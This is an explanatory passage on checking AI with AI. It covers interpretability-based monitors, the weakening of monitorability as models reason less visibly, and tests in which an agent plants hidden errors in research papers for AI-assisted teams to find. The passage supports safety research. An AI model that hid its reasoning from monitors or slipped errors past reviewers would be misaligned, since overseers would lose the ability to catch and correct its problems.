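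Using AI to check AI can still work if some of the evidence comes from a different source. One candidate is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on a full account of how neural networks work but now prioritizes research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it out, so people may catch fewer problems by reading their answers and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

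Reading a model's internal activity could reveal a problem that its written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. People also have to check that the translation is accurate, which is difficult when nobody independently knows what the model was thinking.

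Cases with known answers can test both the tools and the people who use them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed a simpler version, in which safety researchers would unknowingly receive faulty AI output. Its author now thinks that plan mostly doesn't work as designed, but that a similar one might.

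Planted errors include only the kinds that somebody thought to plant. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using real research projects that finished too recently for the models to have learned the results. Agents would continue a project from its early notes, and researchers would compare the agents' conclusions with what the original team found. These projects contain mistakes that nobody designed, including some that misled experts for months, so they come closer to the errors that matter. But they can't include questions that human researchers have never answered, such as whether a model more capable than its overseers is safe.
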